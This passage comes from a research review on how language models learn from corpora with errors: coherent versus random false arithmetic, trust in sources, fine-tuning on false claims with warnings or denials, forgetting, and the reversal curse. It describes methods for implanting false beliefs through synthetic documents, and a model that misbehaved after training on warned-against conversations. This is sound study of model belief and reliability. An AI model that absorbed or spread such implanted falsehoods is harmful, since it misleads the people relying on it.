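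In one condition, which bears directly on deduction, the false rule for addition gives answers that are one too high, and the false rule for subtraction gives answers that are two too low. Under these rules 5 + 3 is 9, and 9 − 3 is 4, so adding three and then subtracting it turns 5 into 4. Anyone who put the two rules together could deduce that they conflict with the ordinary idea of subtraction. But the smallest models preferred the correct solution in only 49.0% of pairs, about the same as for any other coherent rule. The conflict seems not to have affected them, presumably because they could predict each line of text without comparing addition with subtraction.

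Krestnikov also added checks to the coherent-error problems, so that a false result in one kind of mathematics had consequences in another. Pair accuracy rose from 47.2% to 70.9% in the smallest models, and from 51.4% to 60.5% in models with 86 million weights. Krestnikov measured only pair accuracy here. If the aggregate share showed the same effect, this would be good evidence that models can use a contradiction to reject a false rule. The checks may instead have raised pair accuracy by making the false solutions more varied.

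### Errors that the model can predict

Random errors take more information to describe than coherent ones, and a model cannot predict which wrong answer will appear. Krestnikov's learnable-selector experiment tries to separate these two differences. Each false answer is the true result plus an offset from a fixed table of ten numbers, and a selector determines which offset to use. In the easiest version, the selector is the last digit of one number in the problem. For example, if that digit is 4, the offset might always be 6, so 34 × 7 would be given as 244 instead of 238. Harder versions use the sum of two or three last digits.

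In a further version the selector depends on all the numbers in the problem, and no model ever learned it. That version and the random one draw on the full range of about 17 possible false answers. The aggregate shares for the right answer, on problems absent from training, were:

| How the corpus picks the false answer | 474 million weights | 3.08 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
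| From all the numbers in the problem | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| From three last digits | 48.8% | not run |
| From two last digits | 49.2% | not run |
| From one last digit | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| One coherent rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |

The right answer has an advantage only when the model cannot predict the error. The three versions that share the table of ten offsets store the same information, so predictability looks like the better explanation. Krestnikov cautions that the 43.4% could mean that the model moved towards the false system, or only that it became less sure of the right answer. Compared with just the false answer that the selector would pick, the right answer still gets 65.1%. Together these averages imply that roughly 43% of the probability went to the right answer, 24% to the selected false answer and a third to other false answers. A model that had mastered the false system would give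 almost no probability to that last group. The random and one-digit corpora also contain different problems, which may not be equally hard for the models.

### One exception and three withdrawn claims

One experiment does not fit the finding that models don't favour the truth over a coherent false rule. Krestnikov tested false rules that required the model to store 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. The one-constant case is a single false rule, so the aggregate share should have been 50%. But it was higher at every model size, from 62.6% at 3.5 million weights to 55.6% at 86 million. Krestnikov leaves open what makes this rule different. So it is too strong to say that a network never favours the truth over a consistent falsehood, though none did in the other single-rule conditions.

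The first version of the work, *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, which appeared in March 2026, claimed that the preference for truth grows steadily with the length of the shortest description of the false system. The ladder undermined this claim. At 86 million weights, the right answer's aggregate share is 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% on successive rungs. Its share on the pairwise measure, which seems to support the claim, rises from 55.6% on the first rung to 71.8% on the last. A related experiment assigned each problem one of several false rules at random. In the smallest models, pair accuracy rose from 46.6% with one rule to 88.3% with ten, while the aggregate share fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. The models could not predict which false rule was coming, and this uncertainty showed up in the pairwise comparison as a preference for truth.

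Krestnikov withdraws that claim, along with the claims that coherent errors score below chance, which was an effect of their length, and that models of every size prefer the truth. Krestnikov tested the headline result rigorously and reported where it failed, which is a reason to trust the remaining findings, but they are much more modest than the original title suggested.

### Wikipedia text

Krestnikov also ran the experiment on real prose, replacing names, dates and places in Wikipedia paragraphs. In the coherent version, each item gets the same replacement everywhere, so every mention of Paris might become Oslo. In the random version, the replacement changes each time. Across models with 3.5 million to 86 million weights, pair accuracy was 45.9% to 48.7% for coherent substitutions and 69.5% to 71.5% for random ones.

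Only the coherent result is very informative. A typical paragraph in this test had eight replaced items, each with many possible substitutes, so any particular false paragraph is extremely improbable, and a model that only copied frequencies would favor the true paragraph in nearly every pair. For paragraphs with a single replaced item, the true version's share of the total probability can be calculated, but there are about 2,800 possible false versions, and even a model trained on unaltered Wikipedia gave the true version only 5.6%. The coherent figures suggest that a network trained on prose does not reject a falsehood that the prose repeats consistently.

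### How far the design reaches

These experiments show what next-token training favours on its own. The models have had no instruction tuning and no human ratings, and the right and wrong solutions share a format, so writing style doesn't distinguish them. Any preference between them must therefore come from the structure of the answers and how the network learns them.

The preference for right answers over random errors is fragile, however. On problems absent from training, the right answer's share was only 45.5% at 86 million weights, and it rose clearly above 50% only in the larger Qwen3 models. A GPT-2 model almost the same size as the smallest of these reached 51.2%, which is too close to 50% to show a preference, so the effect may depend partly on the architecture. The lack of a preference for right answers over errors that follow a coherent rule is more robust, since it appears from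 the smallest models to the largest.

All the clean measurements come from formal mathematics and from one author. Frontier models are much larger, are trained on text full of cues about its sources, and go through further training. Kalai and colleagues note that this further training reduces some errors that base models copy from their corpora, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A chatbot might therefore reject a consistent falsehood that its base model would repeat, and Krestnikov makes no claims about production models.

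### Random errors in other experiments

Other groups have trained models on flawed data using different tasks and measures, and their results on scattered errors mostly fit this pattern. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world, each with their own mistakes. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on this writing rather than training a model from scratch, but all the names were invented, so the facts could not have been in GPT-2's original training data. With 100 experts who were each right about 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. When it instead picked answers at random in proportion to the probabilities it gave them, its accuracy stayed close to 20%.

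The truth became the most common answer without gaining much probability, which is another form of the distinction between pair accuracy and aggregate share. Abreu and colleagues warn that people who know little about a topic often share the same misconception, in which case taking the majority answer does not remove it. A model can still do better than its sources if experts write more about what they know than about what they don't.

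*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that networks learn a rule. The study trained small transformers from scratch on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of which had random wrong answers. Partway through training, the model gave the correct sum for nearly all the corrupted examples, although it had seen only a wrong answer to each. A model that relied only on the training answers for each particular sum could not have done this. With more training, it memorised the wrong answers, as minimising the loss requires, but still added correctly on new sums. Du and colleagues expect this ability to collapse if the share of errors becomes high enough.

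It is unclear how high the share of wrong answers can be before a network fails to learn the rule. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained mostly simple two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, with up to 80% of the answers wrong. In this kind of addition, the count returns to 0 after 112, much as a clock starts again after 12. The networks did badly on new problems. But the weights attached to each unit contained a wave pattern, and when Liu and Lu kept only its strongest frequency, the network was almost perfectly accurate. It had learned to add, but the errors it had memorised had obscured the result.

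This is less surprising than it sounds, because the errors are spread over 112 alternatives and the right answer, at 20%, is still far more common than any one of them. The two studies differ on the order of learning. Du and colleagues' model learned the rule before it memorised errors, whereas Liu and Lu's networks fitted the wrong answers slightly sooner than the right ones. Liu and Lu suggest this is because every update in their training method uses the whole training set, and each wrong answer can affect the weights more than a right one. The networks and error rates also differ between the studies, so neither order appears to hold generally.

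### Consistent errors and rival rule systems

Results from another experiment are consistent with Krestnikov's conclusions about systematic errors. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes a model that learned to add numbers of up to ten digits and then trained on its own answers to longer sums. Its own mistakes did more harm as training data than random wrong answers did at a similar level of accuracy, probably because a model's mistakes follow patterns that further training can reinforce.

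In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained small transformers on an equal mix of move sequences from two versions of Othello. In the ordinary game, a player who traps a line of the opponent's pieces flips all of them. In the variant, only the two outermost pieces flip, so the same opening moves can lead to different boards and different legal replies. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is the best possible prediction, a model trained on both games scored 0.991 on the ordinary game and 0.983 on the variant. Models trained on only one game scored 0.995 and 0.988 respectively.

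The model learned both sets of rules. When the moves so far are legal in both games, the best prediction is an average of the predictions for each game, weighted by how probable each game is. Suppose the games are equally likely, the first allows four moves, the second allows eight, and the moves in the training data were chosen at random from the legal ones. A move that is legal in both games should get a probability of 0.5/4 + 0.5/8, or about 0.19, and a move that is legal only in the first should get 0.5/4, or 0.125. To predict this well, the model has to both work out what each set of rules allows and weight the results by frequency. Similarly, a model with no preference between true algebra and a coherent false algebra may have learned both very well.

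### Errors that cluster

In Krestnikov's corpora, errors in different problems are independent, but in real text, false statements tend to cluster. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, checked this in a collection of news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the mentions of these events were false, so if errors were independent, two mentions from the same article would both be false about 0.044% of the time. The actual rate was roughly double that, at 0.09%.

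They then trained tiny transformers from scratch on pairs of statements that were either both true or both random. If the first statement is wrong, the model does better to spread probability across the possible answers to the second. When there are very many possible answers, distinguishing true pairs from random ones lowers the model's average loss on the second answer by H(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ) nats, where ρ is the fraction of true pairs. This is 0.693 nats when half the pairs are true and 0.056 when 99% are. The models first memorised the facts and later developed an internal signal that separated true pairs from false ones, even when 99% of the pairs were true.

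Representing truth therefore helps a model predict the next token, but in these experiments the "true" answer is only the one that appears most often with a given subject. If the same falsehood appeared most often, the signal would mark it as true. The signal helps the model predict false text as well as true text. When the model detects that a page is unreliable, it lowers its confidence in the true answer on that page, which improves its predictions of the text but makes it less likely to give a reader the true answer.

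### When a written step conflicts with the problem

In the experiments so far, the conflict is between different texts or different answers. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) put it inside a single calculation. They trained small transformers from scratch on two million short chains such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. The arithmetic is modulo 97, so −1 becomes 96. In some chains, they replaced the intermediate result (18 in this example) with a random number but left the final answer unchanged. The model could then predict the answer from the written step, which takes one operation, or from the original problem, which takes two.

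When errors in the written step were rare, the trained model worked out its answer from that step. If Wang and colleagues altered the step, the answer changed too, as expected if the model was reasoning from it. Above a critical error rate, the model stopped using the step and calculated the answer from the original problem. This critical rate was higher for harder problems, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a bias towards simpler rules.

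In one set of runs, the model's response to conflicting data changed during training. With errors in 10% of the steps and 1% of the problems, the model at first relied on the step. Later, it spread its probability almost evenly over all 97 numbers whenever the step and the problem implied different answers. In the end, it relied on the problem. When both sources had errors 10% of the time, the model stayed at the second stage and kept spreading its probability almost evenly when they conflicted. The models had learned the arithmetic in every case, and the error rates in the training data largely determined which numbers they applied it to.

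## Fine-tuning on unreliable sources, warnings and denials

A large pretrained model has had much more opportunity than Wang and colleagues' small transformers to learn which kinds of text to rely on, because some kinds in its corpus agree with the rest more often than others do. To test whether it has learned this, researchers fine-tune it on new claims with different sources or warnings, then ask it questions to see which claims it adopted.

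### Learning which sources to trust

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each of them two conflicting versions of their date and place of birth, university, degree subject and employer. For each person, five biographies in one style contained the first version, and five in another style contained the second. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on all the biographies and compared the probabilities it assigned to short statements of each version. Both versions appeared equally often, so a model with no preference would favour each in half the tests.

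| Styles compared | Tests in which the model favoured the first style's version |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Good spelling and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |

The preference varied by type of fact. Between newspapers and novels, the model favoured the date of birth given in the newspaper in 80.1% of tests, but the employer given in the newspaper in only 55.0%.

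When Li and colleagues rewrote the test statements in a novelistic style, the model still favoured the newspaper version in 64.8% of tests. An ideal predictor that had learned to use style as a cue to the source would have given the novel's version. The style of the training text therefore seems to have affected how well the model learned a claim, and not only the contexts in which the model would repeat it. This need not involve trust, since formal text may be easier to learn from. LLaMA-2 also learned newspaper and scientific biographies faster when nothing contradicted them.

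A second experiment makes the trust explanation more convincing. Li and colleagues attributed conflicting biographies to two sets of invented newspapers, A and B. For one group of people, they added biographies without a named source, which agreed with A or B in a chosen ratio. For a second group, they gave the model only one biography from each set. When the added biographies were split evenly, the model had no clear preference about the second group. When most of them agreed with A, it favoured A's claims about the second group too. It could learn this even when the only cue was whether the newspaper's volume number was above or below 1,000. Similar additions removed the model's preference for newspapers over novels when they agreed with both equally often, and reversed it when they agreed with the novels nine times out of ten.

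This resembles a sensible inference, in which we trust a source on claims we cannot check because it was right about those we could. But the model can only check a source against the other texts, so it would also come to trust a source that repeats a popular error. Li and colleagues did not repeat the experiment in pretraining, so they can only suggest that the original preference for newspapers arose this way.

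In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) removed style from the experiment. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases and marked each "source" with a random six-character tag. They then fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion weights, in two stages.

In the first stage, the model saw definitions linking an alias to a person, such as a tag followed by "xyz Cleopatra", and separate questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with one tag always matched the answers. For example, if xyz was defined as Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "Queen". Definitions with the other tag never matched, so if abc was defined as Socrates, the answers about abc described somebody else.

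The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases. One third of them carried the reliable tag, one third the unreliable tag, and the rest a tag the model had not seen before. There were no questions, so nothing in this stage showed which definitions were useful. After this stage, the model answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag rather than the unreliable one. The difference was small but clear over 20 runs. Training loss was essentially the same for both kinds of definition, so the model had learned to predict them about equally well but made more use of those tagged reliable. Ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text, an effect Krasheninnikov and colleagues call implicit meta-learning.

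The tag could also outweigh direct evidence. In a variant where the tags were right 95% of the time, the model adopted false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag, even though the first stage contained answers showing which were false. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did best on definitions with the new tag, a result that remains unexplained. When the researchers ran both stages together, it did better on definitions with the reliable tag than on those with the new one.

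They offer two explanations, which are compatible. The first concerns gradients, the directions in which training shifts the weights. For a small step of size η taken to learn a definition, the loss on a related question changes by roughly

−η × (gradient on the definition · gradient on the question)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and learning the definition also improves the answer. According to the gradient-alignment hypothesis, the first stage moves the weights to a region where the gradients are better aligned for definitions with the reliable tag. Measurements after the first stage support this, showing better alignment for the reliable tag even on aliases the model had not yet seen. As the hypothesis predicts, the effect also weakened when each training step used more examples, but the model's general performance got worse too.

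The selective-retrieval hypothesis is that the network stores the two kinds of definition in slightly different places and learns to retrieve from only one of them when it answers. To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict which tag had come with an alias from the network's internal activity during a question. The classifier failed for definitions in the usual order (tag, alias, name), so the network probably does not retrieve the tag and then use it to accept or reject the definition. It might still retrieve only from the place where it stored the reliable definitions.

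*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the result as inference to the best explanation, where the hypothesis is that a source is reliable and the evidence is how well its claims fit other training data. This describes the behaviour well, but aligned gradients could also produce it in a network that doesn't represent any such hypothesis.

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model's trust might extend to whole groups of sources. No source is always right, but those that are often right may share features, such as a formal style, and a model could group them into one "truthful persona". They tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Fine-tuning the Alpaca model on true answers to some of the questions raised its truthfulness on unrelated ones from 39% to 74%, and fine-tuning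 on false answers lowered it to 10%. Fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary question-answering data did not improve truthfulness.

The gain may be partly due to the test, because many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. On a separate collection of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score from human judges only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Untruthful fine-tuning lowered it to 31%, so the effect of false answers carried over to other material more clearly than the effect of true ones.

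Joshi and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on equations attributed to invented agents. Each symbol had a true and a false meaning, so the same symbol between 3 and 2 might give 5 (addition) or 1 (subtraction). The models could predict that an agent would be truthful about a symbol they had not seen that agent use, but only if the corpus contained a group of consistently truthful agents. This fits Ravfogel and colleagues' later finding that a truth signal helps prediction when false statements cluster.

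More recent evidence suggests that such trust has little effect in more realistic fine-tuning. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on thousands of synthetic documents that supported a false claim. They varied whether the people and institutions in the documents were famous and credible, fictional, or absent, and this made no difference to how far the models accepted the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday words lowered acceptance somewhat on some tests, though it also made the documents more generic. The results suggest that a credible name adds little when no source disagrees. This is compatible with the findings of Li and colleagues, whose sources did disagree with one another.

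A model may also judge a source correctly and fail to act on that judgement. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites a benchmark that distinguishes this failure from misjudging the source. Failures to act on a correct judgement are easy to find when the source is in the prompt. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models often identified a source as unreliable early in their written reasoning and used it anyway. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports that two models moved towards an answer suggested by a predictor even when the prompt gave its accuracy as 0%.

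### Documents labelled as false

Unlike a random tag, which acquires meaning only through training, a sentence stating that a document is false already has a meaning. Slocum and colleagues tested whether such a sentence stops a model from learning the document's claims.

In their main experiments, the researchers implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Another model wrote 40,000 documents for each claim, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, and the researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from plausible events, such as a golfer's decision in 2022, to what they call egregious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

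Most of the claims affected the models' output well beyond answers to direct questions. A model trained to accept that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the higher temperature in code for a smart oven. Telling the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false made little difference, and neither did longer reasoning. The training documents came from a detailed description of a world in which the claim was true, including some of its consequences, so the model may have read many of the conclusions it appeared to deduce. Egregiously false claims were less stable. The model trained on the inverse cube law applied it to physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

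The researchers then put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer notice also summarised the false story and identified the untrue parts. Both notices reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. Models easily identified the documents as false when asked whether they were trustworthy.

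In 2026 another group tested much heavier warnings and called the result Negation Neglect. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level programming textbook. Several sentences before and after each document stated that its contents were fabricated. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, on each claim, and asked 50 questions about it in various forms. The belief rate is the share of answers that treated the claim as true:

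| How the model met the claims | Average belief rate |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Fine-tuning on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Documents with warnings in the prompt, no fine-tuning | 15.3% |
| Fine-tuning on documents with warnings and the true facts | 39.9% |

Warnings before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim did not help either. When the documents described a claim as fiction, or gave it a 3% chance of being true, a smaller Qwen model's belief rate still rose from 12% to more than 97%. The effect also appeared in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1.

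Naming the real winner helped, as the last line of the table shows, but putting the denial inside the sentence helped most. When the researchers wrote new documents with denials such as "Ed Sheeran did not win", belief fell to 0% for one claim and 7% for another. The 7% was for the claim that Brennan Holloway, an invented man, was a dentist. The model denied this when asked an open question, but still tended to write "dentist" when completing a sentence about him, apparently because the repeated denials had linked his name to the word. When the researchers excluded words related to dentistry from the training loss, the rate fell to 1.6%.

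The problem also affects behaviour. After fine-tuning on conversations introduced as examples of what an assistant should not do, one Qwen model misbehaved about as often as it did after fine-tuning on the same conversations without the warning, though this did not happen with every model.

The two groups agree that plausible claims are the hardest to block but differ on how well warnings work against absurd ones. Sheeran's victory is absurd but physically possible. The later group had also changed how it wrote the documents, in ways it thought made them more persuasive.

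### What the loss requires

The calculation for source cues helps explain why warnings fail. Once a model has trained on enough of these documents, the warning is easy to predict, and most of the remaining loss comes from the story. The model can lower that loss by learning that Sheeran won the race. It could also learn that documents with such warnings describe a Sheeran victory, and still name the real winner everywhere else. Both fit the fine-tuning data equally well, because every document about Sheeran's race has a warning and no other text in the data depends on who won. If the sentence itself says that Sheeran "did not win", the model has to predict the "not", and learning that Sheeran won would make that harder.

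Negation Neglect tested whether the second solution is available. The researchers fine-tuned a model on documents with repeated warnings, together with 150 questions whose answers denied or did not mention the claim. The model learned to reject the claim in conversation, and this did not make its predictions worse: its loss on new documents of the same kind fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same drop as without the questions. But when the researchers removed the questions and continued training on the documents, the model quickly came to believe the claim again. They conclude that models are biased towards representing such claims as true, and leave the origin of this bias open.

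Slocum and colleagues did find one form of labelling that worked. They trained the model on conversations that began with the false story and an instruction to pretend it was true. When they later removed the instruction, the model no longer accepted the claim. They suggest that training had changed only a part of the network used for role-play. In a short follow-up, the Negation Neglect group put a description of the claim in the user's message and did not train the model to predict that description. This also prevented belief, without any role-play. A simpler explanation may be that the model can copy details already in the prompt, so training does less to store them in its weights.

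### Why a learned tag can work where a warning fails

A model can learn to discount text marked with a random string but not a document clearly described as false, partly because the string had predicted something in training. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' first stage, the answers fitted one tag's definitions and contradicted the other's, so a model that treated the tags alike had a higher loss. Li and colleagues' extra biographies made newspapers predictive in the same way. Nothing in fine-tuning did this for the warnings about Sheeran. Pretraining may not have done so either, since few web pages state repeatedly that a story is fabricated and then tell it at length.

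If the lack of earlier examples were the whole explanation, a suitable first stage of training should fix the problem. For many claims, this stage would pair documents carrying warnings with documents that plainly describe the same claims as false. The model would then be tested on new claims. Negation Neglect reports mixed or negative results from a small version of this. A larger version might work, but for now the lack of earlier examples is only a plausible part of the explanation.

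The experiments also have different standards for success. A learned tag slightly shifted the model's uptake, and even the unreliable definitions had an effect, lowering first-stage accuracy a little below that for aliases with no definition. Researchers testing warnings, by contrast, ask whether belief disappears. If the fall from 92.4% to 88.6% is more than chance, it might be a discount of about the size that the tags produced.

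In one test that lies between the two, Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped the first stage and used "is" and "is not" as the tags. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on "is" definitions than on "is not" definitions. It did not do better on them when asked about other facts, such as the country where the person had lived. The model's existing knowledge of what "not" means had only a limited effect on what it learned.

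A reasoner should treat "The following is false: Sheeran won" and "Sheeran did not win" alike, because both rule out the same thing. A model mostly gets this right when it reads the documents in a prompt, with a belief rate of 15.3%, but the rate is 88.6% after fine-tuning on the same documents. The failure therefore does not show that the model cannot understand a denial. Each training step adjusts the weights to make the text more probable, and does not require the network to first work out whether the text is true and then store the conclusion. On this evidence, any inference a model can perform while reading has little effect on what it learns from the text.

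Models do not generally treat Harry Potter as real, which suggests that pretraining handles fiction better than these experiments would predict. One possible reason is that a corpus also contains many pages that discuss the books as books, and these work like a denial in the same sentence as the claim. Fine-tuning on thousands of documents about one claim is also much narrower than pretraining. Retracted scientific papers might be a closer parallel, because they often circulate in full under a short notice. In rough early tests, Negation Neglect found cases where a model repeated a retracted paper's conclusions but acknowledged the retraction when asked about the paper itself. Copies from before the retraction may explain this.

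Small changes of wording also make the effect hard to study. The forum user gabeorosan reported that attributing a false story to a known novelist, or having an expert deny it, reduced belief much more than simply stating that it was false. But the test used a single claim, and gabeorosan later agreed that most of the difference came from phrasing, since whether the denial mentioned athletics or medals mattered a lot.

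### Damage to unrelated facts

A contradiction can also harm unrelated knowledge. Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025), in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, taught the smallest GPT-2 model 2,000 simple facts, such as a person's native language. After they taught it 1,000 facts about invented people and places, it still got about 93% of the original 2,000 right. Updating only neurons that earlier training had used little raised this to 98%.

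In the other condition, the researchers taught the model the 2,000 facts and 1,000 more, then trained it on statements that contradicted some or all of the additional 1,000. The table shows its accuracy on the original 2,000, which the new statements did not mention. For the last column, they updated only the 8,000 neurons most relevant to the new statements.

| Contradicting statements | Unrelated facts still correct, ordinary fine-tuning | Unrelated facts still correct, 8,000 neurons |
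|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 59.6% |
| 100 | 23.8% | 54.2% |
| 1,000 | 18.2% | 19.9% |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned at least 99% of the contradicting statements but could apply only about half of them when the wording changed. Larger models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J-6B, also lost unrelated facts.

Under ordinary fine-tuning, 10 contradictions did at least as much damage as 1,000, so the damage cannot depend only on the number of conflicts. The amount of training may contribute, because the network needed about twice as many passes through the data to learn contradicting statements as to learn new ones. But the damage also appeared in runs that trained only a small set of added weights and used the same settings for both kinds of statement. Clemente and colleagues tested sets of 10 and 100 statements only with contradictions, so it is unclear how much damage comes from training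 a network repeatedly on a few sentences of any kind.

These models are small and old, and the result does not show that every contradiction ruins a network. Slocum and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter Llama could still write code and argue for its position after learning claims that conflicted with its pretraining. However, they mixed ordinary web text into the training data and did not measure the loss of unrelated facts in the same way.

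The damage probably spread because many facts share the same weights, so the large changes needed to overwrite one answer disturb others. In logical explosion, too, a few contradictions affect everything else, but explosion adds conclusions and leaves every original premise in place. GPT-2 lost facts it had known, and no rule of inference leads from a changed statement about one person's native language to a wrong answer about someone else's. The damage also varied with which neurons the researchers updated, whereas explosion does not depend on how the premises are stored.

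Chawla and colleagues' results support this distinction. They trained one network on mixed data from two incompatible versions of Othello, and it played both almost as well as networks trained on only one. Contradictory data alone did not make the network fail, so the problem seems to come from replacing an answer after the network has learned it.

A network can also produce a signal of conflict that training doesn't use. Clemente and colleagues built simple classifiers that used a pretrained GPT-2's activations and gradients to distinguish new, familiar and contradicting statements with about 95% accuracy. The researchers suggest using such a signal to stop before overwriting anything, and storing the new claim alongside the old one with its context, as people do when they remember that Pluto used to count as a planet.

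## Whether models combine facts they learned separately

Two documents can contradict each other even if neither denies anything the other states. If one gives the year a duke was born and the other says he inherited in an earlier year, only someone who compares them will see the conflict. A deductive system that accepted both facts could derive what follows from them, because its rules apply to all its premises, whatever text they came from. Researchers have tested whether a language model can state what follows from facts it learned separately.

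### The reversal curse

The simplest test uses a single fact. Anyone who knows that Alice's husband is Bob can work out that Bob's wife is Alice. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on a fact in one direction fail when asked for it in the other, which they called the reversal curse. A model trained on an invented celebrity's name followed by a description could not supply the name when given the description. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, repeated the test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model still failed, even with 16 attempts at each question.

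Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, explain the failure using a transformer with one layer, in which each name is a single token. When a question concerns a person s and a relation r, the model gives each possible answer y the score

score(y) = ½ [W(y, s) + W(y, r)]

W is a table of learned numbers, with a row for every answer and a column for every name or relation that can appear in a question. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises W(Bob, Alice). The reverse question, "Who is Bob's wife?", depends on a different entry, W(Alice, Bob). Training doesn't raise that entry because Bob never appears in a training question, so every candidate wife gets the same score.

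Their remedy is to add sentences that tell a reader nothing, such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". Ma and colleagues prove that the one-layer model can then answer the reverse questions. In this model, training tends towards tables with a small nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which favours tables built from few independent patterns. A simplified case with one couple shows the effect. Suppose training has set three entries to 1 and left the fourth, x, open:

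| | Question about Alice | Question about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "Alice" | 1 | x |
| Answer "Bob" | 1 | 1 |

For x up to 1, the square of the nuclear norm is (x − 1)² + 4, which is smallest at x = 1. The table with the smallest norm therefore includes the reverse link, although no sentence in the training data stated it.

This looks more like completing a pattern than applying a rule about marriage. Ma and colleagues give "husband" and "wife" exactly opposite representations, so the model does not have to learn that one relation is the reverse of the other. They regard this as an idealisation of what pretraining teaches.

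The remedy was less reliable in a real model. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights on 100 randomly matched couples. Adding "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help. The model instead learned to copy the name in the question, and answered about 60% of questions like "The wife of Bob is?" with "Bob". The remedy worked only after they rephrased the sentence as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". With this sentence and six repeats of each marriage in the training data, accuracy on the reverse questions rose from about zero to about 50%. A test with parents and children gave a similar result.

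Even this success depended on details that are irrelevant to the inference. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers such as 34, but 10% when they were three-token names such as Catalina. Accuracy also rose from 12% to 55% when the researchers doubled the weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training. Models trained to predict the next token can therefore avoid the reversal curse, but a system that had learned the rule would not be so much more accurate with one-token names than with three-token names.

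### What must be so and what is usually so

The rephrased sentences work by turning the reversal into a different task called out-of-context reasoning, in which a model has to connect facts from separate training texts that are not in the prompt. In Ma and colleagues' example, the training texts say that one person lives in Japan and speaks Japanese, and that another person, Mike, lives in Japan. The model should conclude that Mike speaks Japanese. In the marriage data, "Alice's husband" corresponds to the first person. His name is Bob and his wife is Alice, so when a question mentions Bob, the model names Alice as his wife. Ma and colleagues prove that the two tasks are equivalent in the one-layer model.

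The conclusion that Bob's wife is Alice must be true if only one person is called Bob, but the conclusion that Mike speaks Japanese could be false, because he may well live in Japan without speaking the language. A mechanism that extends shared properties will draw both conclusions in the same way, so a correct answer about the marriage is weak evidence of deduction.

*Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction from the Statistics of Language* (Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2026) tests whether models can learn a related distinction from text, between general statements that hold in principle and ones that are just true most of the time. People rated statements on a scale from −3 (completely false) to +3 (completely true). Adding "because they are airplanes" lowered the average rating of "airplanes have wings" only from 2.9 to 2.6, but lowered that of "airplanes have passengers"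 from 1.8 to 0.6. Some psychologists have argued that nobody could learn this distinction from associations, since the two kinds of sentence have the same grammar.

The researchers collected ratings of 208 statements from 84 people, including estimates of how common each property is. They measured how closely six older models, including BERT and GPT-2, associated each thing with its property. These models associated airplanes more strongly with wings than with passengers, but the difference between the two kinds of property largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for how common the properties are. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for ratings directly. With the same control, GPT-3.5's ratings barely differed between the two kinds of property, while GPT-4's differed clearly. Item by item, the correlation with human judgements was 0.21 to 0.28 for the BERT-type models, 0.49 for GPT-3.5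 and 0.61 for GPT-4.

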